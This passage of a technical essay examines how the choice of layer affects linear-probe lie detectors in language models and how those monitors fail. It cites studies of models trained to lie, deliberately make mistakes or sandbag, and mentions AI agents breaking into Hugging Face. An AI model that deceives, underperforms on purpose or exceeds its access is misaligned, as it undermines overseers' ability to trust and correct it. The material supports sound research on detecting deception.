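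The size of some gains is better evidence. On questions from the MASK benchmark, which puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, and luck is unlikely to explain all of that increase. But the average gain of 0.108 would probably be smaller if Natarajan and colleagues had chosen each instruction on separate examples. They held out 50 examples from each of three datasets, but used them to find the single probe that worked best on average, not the best one for each dataset.

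## Rules for choosing a layer and where each one fails

A researcher can avoid inflating a probe's score by choosing the layer before looking at the test data, but still needs a rule for choosing it. Most rules compare layers on data that resemble the training data, so they can select a layer that works well on such data but badly on the statements or lies the probe is meant for.

### A fixed depth

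The simplest rule is to use the same relative depth in every model, often the middle. It requires no search, and test scores cannot influence it. But the best depth varies between models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 to tell honest answers from deliberately false ones. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the best layers as 8 of 26 (31% depth), 33 of 34 (97%), 23 of 48 (48%) and 27 of 62 (44%). The exact position of each best layer means little, though, because the AUROC at all four was at least 0.998 and many other layers may have been almost as good.

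Cooney and colleagues tested one variant of a lie detector that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer. The original version feeds a classifier the probabilities of "yes" and "no", while the variant uses activations from a fixed 80% of the model's depth. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the original and 0.76 for the variant. The comparison includes only one depth, so it is unclear whether the choice of layer caused the drop.

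### The highest held-out score

A more common rule is to train a probe at every layer, score each one on validation data, and keep the best. This directly measures how well each probe performs, at least on data of the same kind.

On an easy dataset, a probe may separate the validation examples perfectly at twenty layers, so the validation score cannot distinguish between them. A more serious problem is that validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts. If every statement is affirmative, for example, the validation score cannot show that the probe at a given layer reverses true and false on negated statements.

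### The earliest layer that reaches the maximum

Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer with the highest validation AUROC and took the earliest one when layers tied. Fixing the tie-break keeps researchers from picking whichever tied layer is convenient. They compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The rule selected a layer between 18 and 34 for eight of the probes and layers 4 and 5 for the other two, with consequences described below.

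The earliest-maximum rule fails when a feature simpler than truth already separates the classes near the input. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) describes an extreme case. A probe for whether a text was positive or negative classified every held-out example correctly at the input of Gemma 3 1B, before any attention or feed-forward step. Accuracy stayed at 100% across almost all 26 layers. The rule would select the input, where the probe cannot be using anything the model has worked out about the text.

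The rule is also sensitive to tiny differences in AUROC. With 100 true and 100 false validation statements, one wrongly ranked pair lowers the AUROC by 0.0001. If layer 8 gets one pair wrong and layer 19 gets none wrong, the rule skips layer 8 even though the two layers perform practically equally well.

### The Earliest Informative Layer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed a more tolerant version. Their Earliest Informative Layer is the first layer l at which

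AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the highest validation score at any layer. The layer has to reach 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best AUROC is 0.99, the cut-off is about 0.966. If the best is only 0.70, the cut-off is 0.69. When no layer qualifies, the rule falls back on the middle layer, but this can happen only if every layer scores below chance, since otherwise the best layer always qualifies.

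Mallen and colleagues went early because their probes found little signal of any kind in early layers, generalised well from middle layers, and were less predictable from late layers. To study this, they fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 datasets each, making 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when "Bob" appeared. For example, in the addition dataset, a "Bob" prompt made the model accept a sum only if the first digit of the stated result was one too high.

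Probes trained on "Alice" prompts were tested on "Bob" prompts. In the training data, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could learn either. On "Bob" prompts the two often differ, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the "Alice" questions and tested on the hardest quarter of the "Bob" questions. At the layer given by the rule, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. It used logistic regression on activations from two copies of each question, one for each possible answer. A final-layer probe trained to predict the "Bob" answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in "Alice" prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between these two probes. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered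 89%. At later layers, however, some probes followed the model's false output.

These results show that a probe can keep tracking the correct answer in a model trained to give a wrong one. They are weaker evidence for the rule, because the curves that suggested it came from the same models. The results also depended on the training method. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In a comparison that left out the largest model, the best method's recovery fell from 76% with LoRA to 69% with training of all the weights.

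Unsupervised probes such as CCS rarely followed the false output at any depth, so the choice of layer mattered less for them. But they were less accurate and recovered only 54% of the gap in the hardest test.

Because the rule avoids late layers, it can choose one too close to the input. For the affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B, it would choose layer 4 or earlier, long before the layers where the probe can rank negated statements correctly. This problem won't show up in the formula unless the validation data include negated statements.

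### The ratio of between-class to within-class variance

It is also possible to compare layers without training any probes. This rule picks the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For equal numbers of true and false statements, one version of the ratio is

R(l) = (1/d) × Σⱼ [(μ⁺ⱼ − μ⁻ⱼ)² / 4] / [(v⁺ⱼ + v⁻ⱼ) / 2]

Here d is the number of values in an activation vector, and j indexes them. For each value, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages over true and false statements, and v⁺ and v⁻ are the variances within the two groups. The numerator is the variance between the group averages, and the denominator is the average variance within a group. Bürger and colleagues used a ratio of this kind to choose the layers for their two-dimensional truth subspace.

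The calculation is fast, and it does not score late layers higher merely because their activations are larger, since the numerator and denominator grow together. But it treats every value separately, whereas a probe can combine thousands of them. A combination may separate the groups well even if no single value does.

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. At the layers they chose in Llama-3.1-8B, the between-to-within ratio was only 0.0003 to 0.0016 across five datasets, so correctness accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance. Probes at those layers still reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.79. The ratio was 8 to 21 times higher when they took activations from the end of the answer's first sentence instead of its last token, so a comparison between layers is meaningful only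 if the token stays the same.

The peak also depends on the task. True and false sums become separable much later than true and false city statements, so the ratio should peak later for arithmetic. Mixing affirmative and negated statements can also move the peak to later layers, where the polarity-sensitive direction is weaker. That direction helps separate true from false statements in a purely affirmative dataset, but it adds to the spread within each group in a mixed one.

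### Activation patching

Activation patching shows where the model uses truth information, whereas the rules so far identify where that information is easy to read. A researcher swaps activations between two prompts, as Marks and Tegmark did with the Chicago and Toronto prompts, and repeats the swap at every layer and token. The researcher then picks a layer where the swap strongly affects the model's answer.

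This protects against a probe that reads information that has no influence on the model. It takes much more compute than a probe sweep, because a 15-token statement in a 32-layer model requires 480 runs for each pair of prompts, while a sweep needs only one run per statement.

Choosing a layer by swapping vectors can also lead to the wrong layer, because a swap replaces the whole vector, including information unrelated to truth. At the first layer, replacing the vector for "Chicago" with the one for "Toronto" changes the answer because it changes the city, not because that vector already represents whether the sentence is true.

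Patching is harder to interpret when the model lies, because the model's answer no longer tracks the truth. In the "Bob" models, the late-layer vectors must affect the output, since the answer comes from them. But some late-layer probes track the false answer, so a layer that strongly affects the output could be a poor place to look for the truth.

Steering experiments also suggest that the layers with the most influence on a model's behaviour may not be the ones where probes detect best. Steering means adding a probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares steering with detection for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection. This is plausible because an early change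 passes through more layers before the model answers, while a detector can use information that those layers have added.

### Criteria that use no labels

Some rules use only the shape of the activations, not labels for which statements are true. The best developed uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 for language models whose activation vectors contain 768 to 4,096 numbers.

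Wang and colleagues estimate it with a method called TwoNN. For each activation vector, the method finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest other vectors. If the points are spread evenly in a small neighbourhood with d dimensions, then

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

In two dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for 25% of points, but in ten dimensions this falls to about 0.1%. If P is the fraction of points for which the ratio of these distances exceeds m, then −ln P = d × ln m, so the dimension d is the slope of a straight line fitted to the measured ratios.

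The intrinsic dimension often has one peak in the middle layers and another, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first reflects abstract meaning and the second the wording needed to predict the next token. Their rule, FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension), is therefore designed to find the first peak. Starting from the input, it rejects any peak after which the dimension rises without interruption over the next few layers (seven in the main experiments) and ends up higher than the peak. It selects the first peak that isn't rejected, or the very first peak if all are rejected.

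Small neural-network probes predicted whether models had answered questions and summarised texts correctly. A wrong answer here is usually an honest mistake, so these are not lie-detection results. The table gives the probes' average test AUROC at the layer chosen by each rule. Llama and Mistral are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Rule | Uses labels | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
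|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest curvature | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest RankMe | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Largest relative gradient | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Most consistent gradient | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

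Curvature is the average angle by which the activations turn from one token to the next. RankMe measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions. The gradient rules measure how strongly or how consistently the validation examples would change the probe's weights.

Of these rules, choosing the layer by validation loss is the closest to the usual held-out rule. FEPoID performs about as well on questions, though validation loss led to a clearly better layer on TriviaQA with Llama (0.786 against 0.752). FEPoID's advantage is larger on summaries, particularly for Mistral. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension did worse than FEPoID in all four columns, often because that layer was very near the output.

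FEPoID saves little work. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, compared with 30 for validation loss, and the researcher still needs labels to train the probe. Its more useful property is that it cannot select a layer because it scored well by chance, unless someone adjusts the window using test results.

Because the rule ignores the labels, it gives the same layer for every property of the same texts. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the best layer for detecting correct answers was far from the best layer for detecting refusals, and a single intrinsic-dimension curve can't identify both.

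### Two probes on Llama 3.3 70B

The two probes for which von Klinski and colleagues' rule gave layers 4 and 5 come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The first, called the instruction probe here, is trained on the same factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest, and it learns to distinguish the two cases. The second, the self-description probe, uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and subtracts the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes".

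Both tasks are easy for reasons that have little to do with lying. An early attention layer can carry the word "honest" or "dishonest" from the instruction to later tokens, and "Yes" and "No" are already different words in the input. This probably explains why such early layers reached the maximum validation score.

Von Klinski and colleagues considered these layers unusually early. For these two probes only, they chose the layer that did best on a separate dataset in which models lie while playing a role. This gave layers 22 and 36. They describe the change as an advantage for the two probes and note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose layers the same way. They also published results for the early layers, so the two rules can be compared on five tests.

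| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona answers | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers under the persona prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer is more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer matches a character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
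| False answer follows the format (compliance) | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

All figures are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. The persona tests (with flat-earthers and similar characters) and the compliance test (with answers in brackets) are described at the start. In the test where the false answer is more likely, earlier turns of the conversation reward wrong answers, which raises the probability of another one. In the belief test, the prompt gives a character a false private belief but lets the character state either answer.

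The instruction probe does much better at layer 22 than at layer 4 on persona answers (0.862 against 0.645) and much worse on compliance (0.170 against 0.520). Its average over the five tests hardly changes, from 0.536 at layer 4 to 0.523 at layer 22. The compliance test has 200 true and 200 false answers, so if the answers are independent, the standard error at chance is about 0.03 and layer 4's score of 0.520 is no better than guessing.

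Layer 22 carries a much stronger signal, but the probe does not seem to detect truth there. In the persona test, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false, and the training data favor a probe that detects this kind of difference. When both answers have the same prompt, the score falls to 0.438. A deeper layer can therefore make a probe better at detecting something other than truth, which raises its score on tests where that feature correlates with truth and lowers it on tests where the two conflict.

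The self-description probe shows the same effect with the sign reversed. At layer 5, most of its scores are close to chance. At layer 36, it ranks false persona answers above true ones about 80% of the time but scores 0.956 on compliance. Reversing its sign would change the persona score to 0.804 and the compliance score to 0.044, which is close to the pattern of several other probes in the study that do well on persona answers and almost completely invert the compliance test. The 0.956 is poor evidence that layer 36 is a good place to detect lies, because a probe with its sign reversed would be expected to score that high on compliance.

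Selecting a layer on the role-play data did not ensure a good result on persona answers, even though these also involve playing a role. A researcher could choose layer 4 or 22, or layer 5 or 36, by giving more weight to one test than another, but none of these layers does well on all five tests.

Changing the training data helped far more. Von Klinski and colleagues' "Lie" probe, which gave inverted results on the compliance test, used layer 20. They built a new probe with the same kind of classifier, token and layer, but added questions with a misleading instruction to the training data. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the prompt.

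The new probe scored 1.000 on compliance, but the added questions were meant to break the link between truth and obedience that this test exploits. Better evidence comes from the persona tests, where scores rose from 0.899 to 0.980 on persona answers and from 0.885 to 0.976 when both answers had the persona prompt. A version without the chemical-symbol topic did equally well, so the improvement probably came from the misleading instructions rather than the extra facts. Layer 20 already contained a much more reliable direction than the one the probe learned from the original training data.

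### Clean selection and unfamiliar lies

Cooney and colleagues' results show that keeping the validation and test data apart does not solve this problem. They chose each probe's layer, classifier type and settings by searching over combinations on the separate validation set.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One type, for example, invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English. To check that the models were lying, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the hidden behaviour.

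| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe ("did you lie?") | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

These are medians, and the prompted lies come from the models before this extra training. Unsuitable thresholds account for part of the fall in balanced accuracy, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell too. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of the 13, so the drop can't come from reusing a probe made for a different version of the model.

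To test whether training itself was the cause, they prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so. The instruction probe failed here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it apparently does not transfer to this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so fine-tuning is the more likely reason for its decline.

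Neither comparison says whether another layer would have worked. A layer chosen on one kind of lie might simply be the wrong layer for another, in which case a better selection rule could repair the probe. Kumar tested this possibility directly on Gemma 3. The test, as Paper Notes describes it, has three stages:

1. Train a probe on one kind of deception, at the layer that is best for that kind, and test it on another kind.
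2. Apply the same weights to activations from the layer that is best for the second kind.
3. Train a new probe at that layer, still using only the first kind.

Moving to the best layer for the second kind of deception lowered the AUROC slightly overall, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion one. Shortfalls of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. If a layer mismatch had caused the failure, the move should have raised the AUROC. Kumar concludes that transfer failed because different kinds of deception lie along different directions.

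This is good evidence against one explanation, but it covers only two models, and all the main datasets used system prompts to produce honest or deceptive behaviour. The best layer for the second kind of deception also may not be the best for transfer. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between types of truth peaked at intermediate layers, so a layer that is best for neither dataset could transfer better than both layers Kumar compared.

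As with the misleading instructions on Llama, broader training data had a much larger effect than moving the probe to a different layer. Kumar tested probes on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on neutral text had an average AUROC of 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983.

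A researcher can also restrict which directions a probe may use within a layer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* divides activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model rates each component by whether its highest- and lowest-scoring examples suggest a form of deception that would transfer to new settings. Training a probe on just the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to an ideal choice of components on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

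## How two layers can give opposite verdicts on one statement

A layer's accuracy is an average over many statements, but an auditor may need to know whether a model lied in one particular reply. Two layers with the same accuracy can give opposite verdicts on that reply, and their averages don't show which verdict is right.

### How often accurate layers disagree

If a verdict can only be "true" or "false", two probes disagree on a statement when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose that their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and that both are wrong on a share b of the statements. Then

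share of disagreements = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

With error rates of 5% and 7%, the two probes can be wrong together on at most 5% of statements, so they must disagree on at least 2%. If they are never wrong together, they disagree on 12%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 11.3%.

The overlap also determines how much to trust the more accurate probe on a disputed statement. That probe is right on every disputed statement if the other probe shares all of its errors. It is right on 75% of them if their shared errors make up 4% of all statements, and on 58% if they share no errors. When the two probes have the same error rate, each is right on half of the statements on which they disagree, even if both are 95% accurate overall.

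Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) study this problem for classifiers in general in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They call it predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. They prove that if the best model's error rate is R and another model's is at most R + ε, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. For layers with error rates of 5% and 7%, this bound is the 12% above.

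They also define discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if you switched to a single competing model, and ambiguity, the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different prediction. Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. In their toy example, 100 points fall into four groups of 25. Four linear classifiers tie for best, and each gets a different group wrong and the other three right. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and all 100 points get conflicting predictions from some pair.

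In a well-known dataset on reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people. Probes at different layers probably disagree less often, because Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers for the ones that conflicted most. A layer sweep produces only a few dozen probes, and nobody selects them for disagreeing.

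### One statement at two layers

As described earlier, probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B get negated statements backwards from layer 4 to layer 10 and recover in the middle layers. The scores below for the true statement "The city of Boston is not in Australia" are invented to illustrate what can happen, because Poulis and colleagues report AUROCs rather than scores for single statements.

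Each score is the sum of a general truth part and a polarity-sensitive part, each from its own direction. The polarity-sensitive part has the wrong sign for negated statements. In this example, the general part is 0.6 and the polarity-sensitive part is 2.4 at layer 8, which is roughly the ratio of the two directions' shares of variance at layer 7. At layer 16, the general part is 2.4 and the polarity-sensitive part is 0.6. At both layers, a score above 0 counts as "true".

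| Statement | Correct verdict | Layer 8 score | Layer 16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston is in the United States | True | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Boston is in Australia | False | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Boston is not in Australia | True | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Boston is not in the United States | False | +1.8 | −1.8 |

The sigmoid function turns −1.8 into a probability of 0.14 and +1.8 into 0.86. The verdict on "Boston is not in Australia" is therefore "false" at layer 8 and "true" at layer 16. Both scores are far from the threshold, so a rule that discarded borderline scores would keep them. A test on affirmative statements would not reveal the disagreement either, because those get the same scores at both layers.

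AUROC measures only how the probe ranks statements, so an AUROC of 0 on negated statements at layer 8 does not determine which ones it classifies as true. If the word "not" raised every negated statement's score at that layer by 3, "Boston is not in Australia" would score +1.2 and "Boston is not in the United States" would score +4.8. The probe would classify both as true, and it would be right about the first only because of the shift.

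A probe can misclassify statements for the same reason even at a layer where it ranks them perfectly. If "not" lowered every negated statement's score at layer 16 by 2.5, the true statement would score −0.7 and the false one −4.3. The AUROC on negated statements would still be 1, but the probe would classify both statements as false.

### Borderline scores, thresholds and directions

Some opposite verdicts come from layers whose probabilities barely differ. If a statement gets a probability of 0.52 at layer 14 and 0.48 at layer 15, the verdicts differ, but both probabilities are close to undecided. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict only when a model's probability differs from the baseline model's by at least a chosen amount. With a minimum of 0.2, the difference between 0.52 and 0.48 is not a conflict, but the difference between the Boston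 statement's 0.14 and 0.86 is. A user could withhold a verdict wherever there is a conflict, and the ambiguity would then be the share of statements without a verdict.

This approach needs probabilities that mean the same thing at each layer. An overfitted probe may assign a probability of 0.95 to statements of which only 80% are true. Each layer's probabilities therefore need calibrating against labelled statements before they are compared.

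Other flips come from the thresholds. Researchers often set a lie detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary replies. If ordinary replies score close to lies at one layer, the threshold there has to be stricter, so the detector may miss a lie at that layer that it catches at another.

Many verdicts can depend on where the threshold is set. In the replication by Cooney and colleagues mentioned at the start, the detection rate on a dataset of role-play lies fell from 96% to 73.2% when they set the threshold from whole replies instead of single tokens. So about 23 of every 100 lies changed from "lie" to "honest", though the lies and the probing method stayed the same.

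The direction of this change is a little surprising, because single tokens usually vary more than averages, so a token-based threshold should be stricter. A possible explanation is that some short replies have extreme averages but too few tokens to affect a token-based threshold much. Cooney and colleagues also note that the original researchers had warned that threshold selection was unstable, and that a small change such as using another layer could greatly alter the detection rate.

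Validation data only partly solve the problem. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that, for image classifiers of childhood pneumonia, replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, more than the choice of model architecture did. A threshold chosen on the test labels, which the paper used only to measure the remaining gap, would have added another 0.083. In one experiment, using an outside estimate of how common pneumonia was in the test data closed 92% of that gap, but an auditor rarely has a comparable estimate of how often a model lies.

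The remaining flips come from a probe direction that tracks something other than truth, as at layer 8 in the Boston example. The probes described earlier that gave higher scores to false answers in the requested format than to true answers in the wrong format have the same fault. Moving the threshold cannot correct it, because the probe ranks some false statements above true ones.

A matched pair of statements can help identify the cause. The natural partner for the Boston statement is "The city of Boston is not in the United States", which has the same form and the opposite truth value. If a layer scores the true statement well above the false one but gives both the same verdict, the threshold is misplaced. If it scores the false one well above the true one, the direction is wrong. If both scores are near the threshold, the layer's scores provide little information about whether statements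 of this kind are true. A single pair could mislead by chance, so a few dozen are better.

### Choosing a verdict by choosing a layer

Suppose each of ten layers gives the wrong verdict on 10% of statements like the disputed one. That is a realistic error rate, since the best single-layer probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on GLM-5.1, a large open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If all ten layers are wrong on the same statements, the chance that at least one is wrong about a given statement is still 10%. If their errors are independent, it is

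1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real layers are usually somewhere in between. The table uses a simple model in which some statements are harder than others. A statement's difficulty gives every layer the same chance of error, and the layers then err independently. (The chances follow a beta distribution with an average of 10%.)

| Correlation between layers' errors | At least one of 10 layers wrong | At least one of 32 layers wrong |
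|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 34% |
| 0 | 65% | 97% |

If no two of the ten layers were ever wrong about the same statement, every statement would have one layer with the wrong verdict, so the layers would disagree more often than if their errors were independent.

This freedom has a larger effect on a single verdict than on an average. In the earlier example of ten equally good layers tested on 200 statements, reporting the best one raised the accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points on average. But someone who wants to show that an honest reply was a lie needs only one layer that flags it. If the layers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 65%, even though each layer's error rate is 10%. An investigator acting in good faith might make the same mistake by trying several layers and stopping at the first one that seems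 to confirm a suspected lie.

In psychology, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the multiverse analysis, which exposes choices like this by repeating an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. They tried it on a published study of whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity and politics. Preparing the data meant deciding, among other things, which days counted as fertile, which women counted as single and whom to exclude. The first of the study's two experiments had found a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012) that depended on relationship status. Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable ways to prepare the same data, and only 7 of them gave a significant result.

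In the second experiment, the result for social attitudes depended heavily on how women who gave one ambiguous answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", were classified. The effect was consistently significant if they counted as single, but not if they counted as being in a relationship. The choice of layer can affect a probe's verdict just as much, and it is often no better justified. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that research choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

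A multiverse analysis of a disputed statement would report the verdict at every reasonable layer. Deciding which layers are reasonable takes some judgement. Steegen et al. say that variation is uninformative when one option is clearly the most appropriate, and variation that comes from options known to be wrong is uninformative too. A "false" verdict on the Boston statement at layer 8 should be disregarded once tests have shown that this probe reverses true and false for negated statements there. But a researcher needs to exclude such layers because of those tests, before seeing their verdicts on the disputed statement.

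### What a reading would need to count as evidence

Courts have had to decide when to admit the results of other technical methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a federal judge must assess whether the method behind expert scientific testimony is valid and can properly be applied to the facts at issue. The judge may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its operation, and whether scientists accept it. The court intended judges to apply these factors flexibly, not as a checklist.

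A probe can meet the testing and error-rate considerations only if its user fixes the layer, threshold, token, training data and method of combining token scores before seeing the disputed reading. Otherwise the verdict comes from a different procedure than the one researchers tested. A 10% error rate measured at layer 16 doesn't apply to a procedure that tries ten layers and reports whichever one flags a lie. That procedure's rate of false accusations would be anywhere from 10% to 65% in the table above.

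The error rate also has to be measured on statements comparable to the one being judged. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes with the most data and the fullest access to the model's layers had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score was only 0.49 on replies where the model answered wrongly to avoid helping with something harmful.

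Some of that last failure may be due to bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in this part of the dataset. It disagreed with 13% of the labels on supposedly honest replies and 34% of those on supposed lies. If all those replies really belonged to the opposite class and were otherwise typical, a detector with a true AUROC of A would appear to score

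0.5 + (1 − 0.13 − 0.34) × (A − 0.5)

For A = 0.99 this is 0.76, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain a score of 0.49. But an error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and labels for lies are particularly hard to check.

The number of comparable statements also matters. If a probe with a fixed layer and threshold makes no errors on 59 independent statements, a researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the probe must make no errors on 299 statements. Few datasets of realistic lies contain that many examples of one kind of lie.

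The chance that a particular accusation is wrong depends on how often the model lies, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose that a detector catches 73.2% of lies, wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and monitors a model that lies in one reply out of 100. In 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag about 73 lies and wrongly flag 99 honest replies, so only about 42% of the flagged replies would be lies. A flagged reply would be much more likely to be a lie if an investigator already had good reason to suspect it.

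Finally, whoever presents the reading should disclose the verdicts from all layers and the reasons for excluding any. Steegen et al. explain that fixing the choice in advance stops researchers from choosing after they have seen the result, but doesn't reveal whether another reasonable choice would have reversed it. If layer 16 gives "lie" and layers 15 and 17 give "honest", a court or an auditor should know that, even if the protocol named layer 16 a year earlier.

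Disclosure requires access to those layers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes how AI companies resist giving that access, citing trade secrets and privacy. A company that provides activations from only one layer in effect chooses which layer auditors can test. Outside investigators may get even less. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three external researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

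These requirements would be excessive for some uses. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one auditing tool among many. If a probe only selects transcripts for a person to read, a wrong verdict at one layer leads that person to read a transcript unnecessarily or to miss one that another tool might catch.

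### When many layers agree

When many layers agree, their shared verdict deserves more trust than a verdict from one layer to the extent that the layers make different errors. If ten layers each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong is less than one in a billion. In the model behind the table, that chance rises to 1.7% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 6% with a correlation of 0.8. Errors in neighbouring layers may well be similar enough for the 0.8 figure to apply, in which case unanimity among ten layers lowers the error rate only from 10% to 6%.

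A shared confounder can remove even that benefit. An investigator who checked only layers 4 to 10, where the probes in the Boston example are inverted, could find that they all classify "The city of Boston is not in Australia" as false because they all respond to whether Boston and Australia match. Adding more layers of the same kind would make the verdict look more secure without making it more likely to be right.

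Probes on different models can share errors too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares pairs of models and finds that, at the final layer, the two probes agree in calling about 10% of false claims true. If their errors were independent, each probe would have to accept roughly 32% of false claims to produce that much false agreement. Probing both models at three quarters of their depth gave almost the same figure, 10.1%. These figures are averages over pairs of models, so they don't show whether the probes accepted the same false claims at both depths.

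Agreement between layers is therefore most informative when those layers have already been tested on statements for which truth and the likely confounder would lead to opposite verdicts. For the Boston statement, those would be other negated sentences about cities. If the layers that agree on Boston also classify those sentences correctly, the confounder is unlikely to explain their agreement. This test covers only the confounders that someone has thought of.

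## Reading several layers instead of choosing one

A researcher can combine information from several layers into a single score by averaging the scores of probes trained separately at each layer, training one classifier on the activations of several layers together, or training a classifier on how the activations change from layer to layer. With each method, the researcher still has to make choices, such as which layers to include and how much weight to give each one.

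### Averaging separately trained probes

If a researcher has trained probes at m layers, the averaged score of a statement x is

S(x) = (1/m) × [s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₘ(x)]

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained logistic regression probes at every layer to classify statements in the prompt as true or false, then averaged the scores across layers. For comparison, they chose a single layer using only the training data. They also tried Fisher's linear discriminant, which learns a separate weight for each layer. The table gives the test AUROCs, averaged over the six models.

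| Dataset | Single layer | Plain average of all layers | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
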